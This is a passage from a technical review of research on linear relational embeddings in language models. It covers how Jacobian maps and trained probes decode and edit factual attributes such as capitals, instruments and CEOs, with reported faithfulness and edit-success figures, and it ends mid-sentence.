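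Four simpler methods did worse on every type of relation. The first fed the subject's vector directly to the output head, which works only if the answer is already prominent in that vector. Another added a fixed vector, the average difference between o and s. Its poor results show that the matrix is needed, since a fixed vector would be enough if a relation were a constant displacement, as in the word-vector arithmetic that gets from "king" to "queen". Applying the LRE method to the subject's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, also did badly, so the map relies on attributes that the early layers add.

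The last comparison was a linear regression from s to o, trained on eight examples. Eight pairs of vectors determine an affine map only along the seven directions in which the eight subjects differ, and GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. A Jacobian contains a slope for every direction, even when computed from one example. The regression did worse than the Jacobian, but this is stronger evidence about how efficiently the two methods use examples than about linearity. A map trained on hundreds of subjects might do better than the Jacobian.

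### An approximation of the model's own computation

The matrix in a Jacobian map comes from differentiating the layers that the model uses to get from subject to object, not from training the map to produce right answers. So when the map works on new subjects, that is evidence that the model's computation is close to affine over the subjects of that relation. This evidence concerns the overall effect of those layers. It doesn't show which heads or MLPs produce the effect, and many different mechanisms could have the same Jacobian.

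The map also describes the model's computation only for ordinary prompts. Hernandez and colleagues tested it on 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J answer wrongly, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starting the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer 2 percent of the time. The map for capitals, applied to the last mention of England, gave the true answer as its top token in 54 percent of cases and among its top three in 71 percent. When the prompt instead included an instruction to repeat the false statement, the map's top token was right in 63 percent of cases and the model's in 3 percent. The subject's vector still contained the fact, and the map could decode it even though the model's answer came from elsewhere in the prompt.

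Faithfulness also depends on the layer. For athletes' sports, the map worked on GPT-J's hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the hidden state describes the athlete in earlier layers but is used to predict the next word after the name in later ones, and that the model may erase the athlete's attributes to make room. As evidence, they report that faithfulness kept improving in the later layers when the sport came immediately after the name in the prompt ("Roger Federer tennis").

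That test is inconclusive. When the answer comes right after the name, the last token of the name is also the final token of the prompt. The subject's vector therefore becomes the output vector as it moves up the layers, and mapping one to the other gets easier near the top whatever happens to the athlete's attributes. The collapse could also occur because attention heads have already copied the sport to the final token. After that, changing the athlete's vector no longer changes the answer, so the Jacobian shrinks even if the sport is still in the vector.

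### Training the map on examples

A trained probe avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the later layers do. A probe is a small model, here an affine map, that researchers fit to predict something from hidden states.

Valer and colleagues trained probes to reproduce a model's probabilities. They first chose a question and a list of permitted answers, such as "past", "present" and "future" for the tense of a sentence. The model saw the sentence with the question and gave each answer y a probability p(y). The probe saw only the hidden state for the sentence without the question. It had a weight vector and a bias for each answer, which gave one score per answer, and a softmax converted the scores into probabilities q(y). Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

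Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y)),

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of whole sentences, with 8,000 to 10,000 sentences for each property. At Llama's middle layer, the probe's top answers on held-out sentences agreed closely with the model's:

| Property | Agreement (F1) | Agreement with shuffled vectors (F1) | KL divergence |
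|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Subjectivity | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false answers. The shuffled version trained the same probe on hidden states paired with the wrong sentences, so its scores show how well the probe could do without information about the sentence. Gemma's results were similar for tense and truth but weaker for language (0.62). Its subjectivity score meant little because Gemma gave almost the same answer to every sentence, so always guessing that answer would have scored as well.

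Matching the top answer is easier than matching the probabilities. A linear classifier trained only on Llama's top answers matched them about as often as the KL probe did, but its KL divergences were between 0.17 and 0.79. Faithfulness also compares only the top token, so it too can be high when the probabilities don't match.

Valer and colleagues also ran the Jacobian method on the same properties. It came close to the probe only for truth, where it did slightly worse on Llama and slightly better on Gemma. They conclude that the method misses linear structure the probe detects.

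However, the comparison gave the probe an advantage. The probe trained on thousands of sentences, while the Jacobian method used five. The two methods needed different prompts, and with the Jacobian method's prompts the models were sometimes strongly biased, for instance towards answering "Arabic" and "Swahili" when asked about a sentence's language. The search for β also went no higher than 5, and it selected 5 in four of the eight combinations of model and property, so a larger value might have worked better. Still, the results show that a failed Jacobian map is weak evidence against linearity. They are less informative about stored facts, because the language or tense of a sentence is visible in its words and the model doesn't have to recall it.

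Ravfogel and colleagues did test stored facts, in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their data, which they compiled with the language model Claude, covered 42 relations and 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they fitted an affine probe from the subject representation to the output head's vector for the first token of the answer. The probe's matrix had a rank of at most 512, so it could use at most 512 independent directions of its input. Training maximised the cosine similarity between the probe's output and the correct vector. Only the output's direction mattered, so the probe needed no scale factor like β.

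This is a harder target than the one in 2023, because an LRE only has to produce a final hidden state that leads to the answer, whereas this probe's output has to point more closely at the answer's own vector than at any other in the vocabulary. On subjects not used in training, the probe at each model's best layer ranked the right token first (Hits@1) in 58 to 66 percent of cases when the subjects were people and 33 to 46 percent when they were films, depending on the model.

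The researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata, to check that the result didn't depend on facts compiled by a language model. They used three of the models and kept only facts for which the correct token was among the model's top three predictions. The probes' Hits@1 was between 0.53 and 0.55. Always giving the most common answer scored between 0.14 and 0.18, so the probes clearly met the requirement to beat a constant answer on new subjects.

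Testing on held-out subjects is essential here, because most of the training sets were small enough for an affine map to fit even shuffled answers. The data on people, for example, left about 690 individuals for training, while hidden states in these models have up to several thousand dimensions. Films and programming languages had fewer training subjects than the 512 directions the probe could use, so the limit on rank did not effectively constrain the fit.

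The probes also did fairly well on the input embeddings, before the first layer. Ravfogel and colleagues scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for an answer ranked first, ½ for one ranked second, and so on. For people, the score was 0.44 there and 0.69 at the best layer. A name can suggest someone's gender, language and country without any recall of the person, so part of each score probably reflects such guesses. The score improves as the layers process the name, in line with the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described.

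The probes' scores rose through the middle of the network and levelled off, with at most a slight dip at the end, whereas the Jacobian maps' scores collapsed in the later layers. The probes were tested on models other than GPT-J, so the comparison is indirect, but it favours the explanation that attributes stay in the subject's vector after the model has stopped reading them from there.

A successful probe shows that information is linearly available in a vector, but the model may not use that information, or may read it differently. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their evidence from pretrained models as correlational. A probe can therefore find an attribute that plays no part in the model's answer, whereas a Jacobian map can fail on an attribute that is present and perfectly linear.

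### All equivalent models or none

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) proved in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, if one model represents a relation linearly, so does every other model that assigns the same next-token probabilities after every possible text. Under these conditions, the linear structure can't be an accident of how a particular model was trained.

Their proof concerns only the last layer. Let f(x) be the final hidden state after a text x, and g(y) the output head's vector for a token y. The score of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the scores determine the probabilities. Different models can produce the same scores. For example, doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves every score unchanged.

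A model represents a question q linearly if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that

f(s + q) = A f(s) + a

for every text s, where s + q is the text followed by the question. The equation only has to hold in the directions that distinguish the relevant answers, such as the names of instruments.

The simplest case is two models of the same dimension whose hidden states and differences between output vectors span the whole space, which researchers call the diversity condition. If these models give the same probabilities, their hidden states must be related by an invertible matrix M, so that f(x) = M f′(x) for every text. Substituting this into the equation and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

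f′(s + q) = M⁻¹AM f′(s) + M⁻¹a.

This is again an affine map from f′(s), so the second model also represents q linearly, with a different matrix.

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models of different dimensions that may not meet the diversity condition. A hidden state can then have components that don't affect any token's score, and two equivalent models can differ in those components in any way, including nonlinearly. The theorem therefore requires that the map reads only from components that affect the scores, and that the directions separating the answers lie in the part of the space that matters for prediction. If Davis's instrument were stored in a component with no effect on the word after his name, a model that stores it linearly could be equivalent to one that stores it nonlinearly.

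The theorem assumes that two models share a vocabulary and assign identical probabilities to every text. Separately trained models never meet the second condition exactly, and the theorem doesn't cover models whose probabilities are only close. The agreement between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B on which relations are easy to decode therefore resembles the theorem's result but isn't predicted by it. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to LREs, because they start from a middle layer.

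The theorem limits what linearity in the last layer can show about unbinding. One model might store facts as bound roles and fillers in its middle layers, while another might look up each fact separately. If the two models had the same output probabilities and the theorem's conditions held, a relation that was linear in one model's last layer would also be linear in the other's.

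## How often the approximation fails, and why

Faithfulness averaged 0.59 in GPT-J but varied widely between relations. LREs matched the model on 98 percent of comparative adjectives (such as "bigger" for "big") but on only 6 percent of company CEOs. None of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried did better than 6 percent on CEOs, and changing the layer didn't help, even though GPT-J could name the right CEO for at least 69 companies.

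Rohweder and colleagues found much the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model with public training data. They tested 28 relations whose subjects are named things such as people, countries and stars. The map for capitals agreed with the model for 87.5 percent of countries, while the map for fathers agreed for 7.5 percent of people. Both groups tested the following twelve relations:

| Relation | Possible answers | Baseline (%) | Faithfulness in GPT-J (%) | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B (%) |
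|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 4 | 88 | 87.5 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 20 | 76 | 95 |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 17 | 59 | 89 |
| Landmark's continent | 5 | 20 (74 for "Antarctica") | 56 | 92 |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 1 | 36 | 80 |
| Person's university | 69 | 1 (59 for "University") | 64 | 59 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 4 | 58 | 40 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 3 | 41 | 47 |
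| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.6 | 21 | 54 |
| Pokémon's evolution | 44 | 2 | 15 | 32 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.3 | 6 | 5 |

The baseline is the score for guessing evenly among the possible answers. In two rows, the figure in brackets is the score for giving the same answer every time, which is far higher. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, left landmarks' continents out of their analysis because 74 percent of the answers are Antarctica. GPT-J got about 800 of the 947 landmarks right, and only about 250 of the 947 are outside Antarctica. At least two thirds of its right answers were therefore "Antarctica", so always giving that answer would have scored higher than the LRE's 56 percent. Capitals are a much better test because no two countries in the data share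 one, so the right answer for a new country is never among the examples used to build the map.

The two columns of scores aren't directly comparable. The GPT-J figures cover only facts the model got right, at the layer where edits worked best. Rohweder and colleagues compared the map with OLMo's answers, right or wrong, and chose the layer and the scale factor β for each relation to maximise agreement. That may account for some of OLMo's higher scores. The approximation fails for the CEO and father relations under both procedures.

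### Large sets of possible answers

Most of the relations that GPT-J's affine maps approximated worst have the names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the model can't encode so many possible names linearly at a single layer and needs a more complicated procedure, perhaps over several layers.

The number of possible answers alone doesn't predict the failures well. GPT-J's maps scored 95 percent on past tenses, which have 76 possible answers in the data, and 93 percent on superlatives, which have 79, but only 15 percent on Pokémon evolutions, which have 44. A linear operation can in principle handle a large set of answers, since the output head uses one to score about 50,000 tokens.

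The size of the set does affect how easily a map can be right without using much information from the subject. Rohweder and colleagues measured this by the average number of subjects per answer, which ranges from 1 for capitals to 189 for continents. Its rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.36, which could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Capitals and CEOs both have one subject per answer, yet they are at opposite ends of the table.

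### Frequency in the training text

Merullo and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' training data. They studied 24 factual relations from the 2023 dataset in GPT-J and two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens. They also estimated LREs at eight points during training.

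Their main measure was edit success, the share of cases in which changing the subject's vector through the inverted map makes the model give the intended new object. They preferred it to faithfulness because a model early in training often gives the same answer to everything, which a map can easily match. Edit success correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59).

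Edit success was above 90 percent once subjects and objects had co-occurred in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps then, so longer training alone doesn't explain the effect. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps.

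The frequency of a fact also affects whether the model knows it, and this effect is hard to separate from the effect on the affine approximation. Constellations are the clearest exception. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars when given five examples. Edit success was only 44 percent. A model can therefore learn rare facts that an affine map does not capture well.

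The evidence for frequency is weaker in other comparisons. On eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation with edit success fell to 0.42. Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict how often a term appeared in training from the quality of the maps. Their predictions were within a factor of ten about 70 percent of the time for objects in relations held out of the fit, but barely better than always guessing the average for subject–object pairs. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, lower than the 0.57 for object frequency alone.

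All of this evidence is correlational, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. A proper test would require retraining a model with some facts made rarer or more common, which they considered too expensive.

### Salience in the subject's vector

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a map works when the answer is prominent in the subject's vector before any question is asked. They measured this with an "entity lens", which resembles an LRE but uses the same neutral prompt, such as "Miles Davis is known for", for every relation.

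To build the lens, they took eight reference subjects of the same type, such as eight other people, and computed the Jacobian Jᵢ at each one's vector sᵢ. For a new subject with vector s, the lens computes

mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

and the output head turns the result into a ranking of all tokens. The ranking reflects what sets the subject apart from the references. For Russia, for example, it might favour "vodka" over "Europe". They then looked up the rank of the model's own answer to the question about the relation. For the country a city is in, the median rank was about 3. For athletes' sports it was about 17, and for CEOs about 32,000.

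Across the 28 relations, the rank correlation between this measure and faithfulness was 0.74, even though the lens is given neither the relation nor its objects. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80, and controlling for the number of subjects per answer and how common the answer tokens are raised the correlation to 0.78.

As a check, they let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the text included the right answer. It named the country for 96 percent of cities, but the father for only 11 percent of people. These rates correlated (0.57) with how often the lens ranked the right answer in its top five. However, the text named the capital for only 29 percent of countries, even though the affine map for capitals is among the best.

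The lens predicts faithfulness poorly when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. Positions in sport and fathers' names have similar median ranks, about 4,400 and 5,100, but the map for positions has a faithfulness of 61 percent and the map for fathers 7.5 percent. There are 14 possible positions and 968 possible fathers. In general, the more subjects shared each answer, the further faithfulness exceeded the lens's prediction (rank correlation 0.60).

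The method is also much less informative about individual facts than about relations. Within a single relation, the correlation between the lens's and the LRE's rankings of an answer ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. The results depend on the model and the prompt. The correlation across relations was only 0.43 in GPT-J, where feeding the subject's vector straight to the output head did slightly better. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation across relations ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 over eight wordings of the neutral prompt.

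The lens and the LRE also both average Jacobians at a middle layer, so some of the correlation could come from subjects whose vectors have little influence on the output under any prompt. Frequency and salience may also be two stages of the same explanation, if frequent co-occurrence makes an attribute prominent.

If salience does matter, that counts against exact unbinding, because unbinding in a tensor product representation recovers an obscure filler as accurately as a prominent one. In an approximate code, a filler stored with a larger weight stands out better against the noise from other pairs. A loose collection of associations would show the same pattern, so salience doesn't distinguish it from approximate unbinding.

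### Accuracy and similarity

McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, attribute the limits of the maps to two other factors. Combinations generalise better when the model retrieves them more accurately and when the entities involved are more similar in meaning. According to an earlier version, *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear*, they studied GPT-J with facts such as the colour of a banana.

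The model's accuracy can't fully explain the failures. Hernandez and colleagues scored only facts that GPT-J got right, and the CEO map still failed. Correct answers can vary in certainty, though, so accuracy may matter among those facts too. Merullo and colleagues found that LREs worked about as well when estimated from examples the model got wrong, so errors on those examples don't seem to make the map worse.

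The effect of similarity matters more for unbinding. An unbinding operator for "colour" should work equally well on a lemon and a fire engine, whichever fruits or vehicles the researcher used to find it. If the map works best on subjects similar to the examples, it may instead be a local approximation to a nonlinear function. McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya conclude that the operation depends nonlinearly on the meanings of its parts, and compare this with how people interpret adjective-noun combinations.

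### The type of relation

Relations between forms of a word are the easiest to decode, at least in GPT-J. Comparatives, past tenses and superlatives all scored above 90 percent. The model has little to recall in these cases because the word supplies most of the answer. Antonyms, which depend on meaning, scored 69 percent. But scores for facts about the world range from 5 to 100 percent in OLMo, and the type of relation explains little of that variation.

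Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, report an even sharper division. They took 40 relations between words and tested three sources of word vectors: GloVe, an older method, and the neural models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They call a relation linear if there are two matrices L and R such that

Le₁ + Re₂ = 0

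for the vectors e₁ and e₂ of every related pair, and for no unrelated pair. Their error measures how far the best matrices fall short of this. It was 0 for inflection (as in plurals) and derivation (as in adding "-ness"), 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic ones, such as part and whole.

Much of this division follows from the definition, whatever the word vectors are. Suppose the related pairs include India–Hindi, India–English and UK–English. Adding the equations for the first and third pairs and subtracting the one for the second gives the equation for UK–Hindi, so the matrices must also classify UK–Hindi as related. Such combinations of pairs are common in relations where items on both sides have several partners. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues observe that the errors are concentrated in these relations, but attribute this to how the models encode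 them.

The zero errors are not very informative either, because the researchers measured error on the same pairs they used for fitting. Derivational relations had about 125 related pairs on average, and a pair of GloVe vectors contains 600 numbers, so matrices that fit one-to-one pairs nearly always exist. GPT-J's scores on new words are better evidence that inflection is close to linear.

### Invented subjects

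Highly linear relations, which the maps approximate well, might also make it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer about a subject it knows nothing about. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* by asking about subjects that don't exist.

They invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as "Tedoso Hall" for landmarks and "Dalete Systems" for companies. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only 5 of the 3,000 prompts. They then asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" The right response was to decline, so any specific answer counted as a hallucination. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the responses, and its labels matched human labels for all 200 responses in a sample.

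They measured linearity separately, on real facts. For each relation, they trained an affine map from subject vectors to object vectors on 75 percent of the pairs. On the rest, they calculated how much higher the cosine similarity to the object's vector was for the map's output than for the subject's vector. In the examples they give, the increase was 0.94 for landmarks' countries and 0.62 for CEOs.

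All four models hallucinated more on relations that were more linear, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. Most of the models hardly hallucinated when the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

For questions about real subjects, 81 percent of the 13,960 answers that didn't match the recorded one were at least of the right kind, such as a real country when the question asked for one. This share was higher for more linear relations (correlations from 0.75 to 0.82), which also had a higher proportion of correct answers.

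These results may reflect the offset more than the matrix. A map that only adds the same vector to every subject gave similar correlations with hallucination, from 0.57 to 0.81. Adding one vector can move any subject towards the region where countries are, without identifying the right country. The number of plausible answers may also partly explain the results. Linearity still predicted hallucination under five of six controls for how varied the real answers are, but the association was no longer significant after controlling for the effective number of different answers.

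An unbinding operator should return almost nothing when a slot is empty, as Plate's did when he asked for the object of "John ate". The models instead gave a country for Tedoso Hall, an invented subject. The country could come from an offset added after a clean unbinding, so this result doesn't rule unbinding out, but a fluent answer of the right type isn't evidence that the model has retrieved a filler. Lu and colleagues didn't apply their maps to the invented subjects' vectors, which would have shown whether the maps give the same false answers as the models.

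### What distorts the scores

Several of the scores above are too high because researchers compare only the first token of each answer. In the data on universities, 29 of the 69 names begin with "University". OLMo gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people, or 59 percent, and the map's faithfulness was also 59 percent. A map that always answered "University" would have scored the same. Parents' names have the same problem, since 968 fathers have only 400 different first tokens in GPT-J. The low scores for fathers therefore mean that the map usually gets even the first name wrong.

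In an extreme case, two relations about presidents, birth year and election year, initially scored 100 percent faithfulness in OLMo. The tokenizer had made the space before each year a separate token, so the model and the map both predicted a space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness was 74 and 79 percent. Without this correction, the lens's correlation with faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

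Default answers can raise scores even when each token is a complete answer. Valer and colleagues suggest a check based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the permitted answers. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives a collapse score of

1 − (entropy of the average probabilities) + (average entropy).

The score is 1 if the model gives the same probabilities for every input, and 0 if it answers each input with certainty and uses all the answers equally often. Gemma scored 0.91 on subjectivity but 0.05 on tense.

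Default answers account for only part of the maps' success across many relations. Lu and colleagues also measured faithfulness on 28 relations, training the maps on some known facts and testing them on others. Faithfulness averaged 0.53 to 0.56, depending on the model, while always giving the most frequent answer scored about 0.20.

Choosing settings on the same subjects used for scoring also inflates the results. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation and reported the best. The scored subjects also included the eight used to build the map and the eight used as prompt examples. For capitals, these made up 16 of the 24 countries. Rohweder and colleagues therefore describe the scores as in-sample estimates.

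Other problems make the scores too low. Some names lead the model to the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top tokens included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it produced words about computer-controlled machining (CNC). A map can't recover someone's occupation from a vector that represents somebody else, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the occupation relation is linear.

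A weak estimator can also miss linear structure, as Valer and colleagues found with the Jacobian method on properties of sentences. But weak estimators probably don't explain most of the failures on stored facts. The maps that Lu and colleagues trained on many examples were no more faithful on average than GPT-J's Jacobian maps, though this comparison is across different models and relations. A larger β doesn't always help. In a test on ten countries, OLMo's currency map got one right at β = 3 and none at β = 5 or 10.

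### What the failures mean for unbinding

A map can fail because the subject's vector doesn't contain the attribute and the model keeps that fact elsewhere. Such a failure doesn't count against unbinding for the attributes the vector does contain. Hochman and colleagues found that Llama often needs earlier states of the subject, which makes this explanation plausible for some facts. CEOs and parents are natural candidates because the lens ranks them so low. But a low rank doesn't prove that an attribute is missing, since the map recovered 74 percent of presidents' birth years even though their median rank was about 28,000.

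Alternatively, the attribute may be present but mixed with others. Rohweder and colleagues tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. OLMo named all 22 capitals correctly, but the map got only 12 right. It was right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset and five of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. This fits the frequency explanation and suggests that the map's 87.5 percent score on the original list overstates how well it separates capitals from other cities.

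Interference in unbinding should produce errors that are the subject's own fillers from similar roles. The role most similar to "capital" is presumably "largest city", so the map should have returned Casablanca for Morocco, Abidjan for Ivory Coast and Zurich for Switzerland. Instead, it returned Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland. For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, it repeated the country's name. These errors look more like general associations than fillers from a similar role, though there are too few to be sure.

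The approximation may also fail because the model computes the attribute from the vector in nonlinear steps. For example, the vector might identify a company, and later layers might use it to look up the CEO. There would then be no unbinding operator for CEOs at the layer where the map starts, even if there were one after the lookup. A map trained on other companies couldn't produce the right answer either, because one company's CEO provides no information about another's.

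Low faithfulness alone can't distinguish a lookup from a missing attribute. Hochman and colleagues' transplant test could, if researchers ran it separately for each relation. If the later layers still produce the right CEO's name from the company's vector alone, the vector is sufficient and the remaining steps are nonlinear. Otherwise, the model also used information from outside that vector.

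## Inverting the map to edit what the model says

An affine map can read an attribute correctly from a subject's vector even if the model never uses that information, so editing is a stronger test. If the map for instruments describes how GPT-J gets from Miles Davis to "trumpet", inverting it should show how to change Davis's vector so that the model answers "guitar" instead. If the instrument has its own slot, it should be possible to make that change while the model still says that Davis comes from Alton.

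### From a wanted answer to a change in the subject

Hernandez and colleagues start from two subjects of the same relation, such as Miles Davis and Cat Stevens. Let s and s′ be their vectors at some layer, and o and o′ the final hidden states that lead the model to "trumpet" and "guitar". If the map is accurate for both musicians, then

o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the offset b, and solving for the difference between the subjects gives

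s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Adding this difference to Davis's vector should make the model answer "guitar". They found that a longer step worked better, so they dropped the factor 1/β, which makes the step 2.25 times as long in GPT-J. They changed the vector at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and counted the edit as a success if the model's most likely next token was the first token of the new object.

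Inverting W directly doesn't work well, because the inverse magnifies whatever W shrinks. For example, W = diag(2, 0.01) doubles the first number of its input and divides the second by 100. If the wanted change in the output is (1, 0.05), the full inverse gives an input step of (0.5, 5). Nearly all of that step is in the second direction, which hardly affects the output, and if the 0.05 was only noise, the edit is mostly magnified noise. Inverting only the larger factor gives (0.5, 0), which is about a tenth as long and still changes the output by (1, 0).

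Any matrix behaves like this example once its input and output are suitably rotated. The factors are called singular values, and a rank-k pseudoinverse, written W†, inverts the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Hernandez and colleagues chose k separately for each relation, with values from 17 to 243 out of a possible 4,096. Edit success rose with k up to about 256 and then declined, while faithfulness stayed level.

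If the map were exact, o′ − o would equal βW(s′ − s), and the edit would be β times the part of s′ − s that lies along the k input directions to which W is most sensitive. The edit therefore moves Davis's representation towards Stevens's in those directions, overshooting because β is greater than 1, and leaves it unchanged in all the others. Whether the edit preserves Davis's birthplace depends on how much of that information lies in those k directions.

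### Edit success in GPT-J

Edit success averaged 0.81 over the relations, compared with 0.59 for faithfulness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, so a map that reads a relation well usually edits it well too. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the researchers chose the layer and rank to maximise faithfulness instead of edit success.

To get an upper limit for comparison, they replaced Davis's entire vector with Stevens's. In the relations they plotted, the edit did about as well as this substitution at every layer. They also tried inserting the final state o′, or the output head's vector for "guitar", at the position of Davis's name. Neither gave the same pattern of results, which is evidence that the edit does more than write the answer into the prompt.

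Both the edit and the full substitution became less effective in later layers, often while the map was still accurate. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that information leaks from the unedited layers below. For example, changing Davis's vector after layer 15 leaves his states in the first 14 layers intact, and information from those states has already reached other tokens. A failed edit at a late layer is therefore only weak evidence that the map is inaccurate.

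A successful edit does show that the model's answer depends on the directions that W reads. But matching the full substitution is ambiguous evidence of unbinding, because replacing Davis's vector with Stevens's changes everything else about Davis along with the instrument.

### Why edits succeed where the map fails

Edit success was higher than faithfulness in 44 of the 46 relations for which Hernandez and colleagues list both scores, sometimes by a wide margin. For countries' currencies, edits succeeded 98 percent of the time and the map matched the model 58 percent of the time. For CEOs, the figures were 31 and 6 percent. The exceptions were comparative adjectives, where both scores were above 90 percent, and stars' constellations, where edits succeeded 27 percent of the time and the map matched the model 41 percent of the time.

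Some of the gap comes from the procedure. The researchers tuned the layer and rank for edit success. The longer step also pushes the output past its target, which helps when only the top token is scored.

Editing is also easier than decoding, which requires the map to find a company's CEO from the company's vector. An edit takes the wanted answer from the model's response to another company, so W only has to indicate which changes in the subject would move the output toward that answer. Any error in the offset b cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. The rest of the network then processes the edited vector, and its nonlinear layers can turn a roughly correct change into a definite answer, much as a clean-up memory does.

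The best layers for editing suggest another explanation, which matters more for unbinding. They were often very early, such as layer 1 for a country's language, layer 2 for the country a city is in, and layer 3 for capitals and currencies. For two relations, the gender of a name and the year of a president's election, the best place to edit was the input embedding, before any layer had run. GPT-J adds many of a subject's attributes after these points. An edit at layer 3 could therefore work by making the vector look like a different country's, so that later layers supply the new country's currency along with its capital and language. Such an edit would partly change the subject without involving a slot. The published scores are compatible with this explanation because they cover only the relation being edited.

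### Directions for single answers

An inverted map can also be used to recognise subjects. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, turned each answer into a direction in the space of subject vectors, so that "located in France" has one direction and "located in China" another. To get the direction for an object, they compute

W†(o − b)

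for training examples with that object, average the results and scale the average to length 1. To classify a new city, they take the dot product of its vector with every country's direction and choose the largest. To edit a city, they subtract the old country's direction from its vector and add the new one's.

They changed the original method in three ways. They mapped to an intermediate layer (layer 21 of 32 in Llama2-7b) instead of the last one. They averaged over all the tokens of an object's name, so that "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton" could have different directions. They also edited the subject at every layer, which prevents the leak from lower layers. They compared the resulting directions with those from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, trained on the same hidden states, and with the average of the vectors of all subjects that share an answer.

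| Source of the direction | Accuracy, Llama2-7b | Edit success, Llama2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Edit success, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted LRE | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average of subjects | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The advantage in accuracy over the SVM was not statistically significant in GPT-J, and the SVM was clearly better on one of the five random data splits. The advantage in edit success was significant in both models. These edit scores aren't comparable with the 0.81 from Hernandez and colleagues, because an edit counted as successful here if the new object merely became more probable than the old one. The dataset was also smaller, since Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, where each object has no second subject to test a direction on.

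The averaging method classified subjects almost as well as the SVM but was much worse at editing. A likely reason is that the average vector for trumpeters contains everything they tend to share, including an association with jazz, which helps to identify trumpeters but isn't what the model uses to name their instrument. The inverted map instead favours directions that affect the answer.

When they estimated the LRE from a single example, the directions worked far better if that example's answer differed from the target. A map estimated from a city outside France gave a better direction for "located in France" (accuracy averaged 0.69) than one estimated from a French city (0.31). They suspect a regularising effect but say they don't understand the result. Saturation may also explain it. Where the model is already certain of "France", small changes to the city may barely affect how strongly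 it favours France, so the slope there contains little information about that answer.

The map can be useful for answers that weren't in the examples used to fit it, which is encouraging for unbinding. However, each direction still requires at least one training subject with the corresponding answer, to supply o. A model that used an unrelated vector for every role–filler pair would also have a separate direction for each combination of relation and object, so the directions' success doesn't show that roles share a code for their fillers.

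### What the algebra predicts about other attributes

If a subject is stored as a tensor product representation, we can predict how an edit made with an inverted map will affect its other attributes. In the earlier two-role example, the binding edit put a tuba in the trumpet's role and left the birthplace, Alton, unchanged. The pseudoinverse edit, which makes the smallest change that works, mixed some of the trumpet into the birthplace.

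The size of this side effect follows from the unbinding vectors. Replacing f₁ with a new filler f₁′ through the pseudoinverse adds

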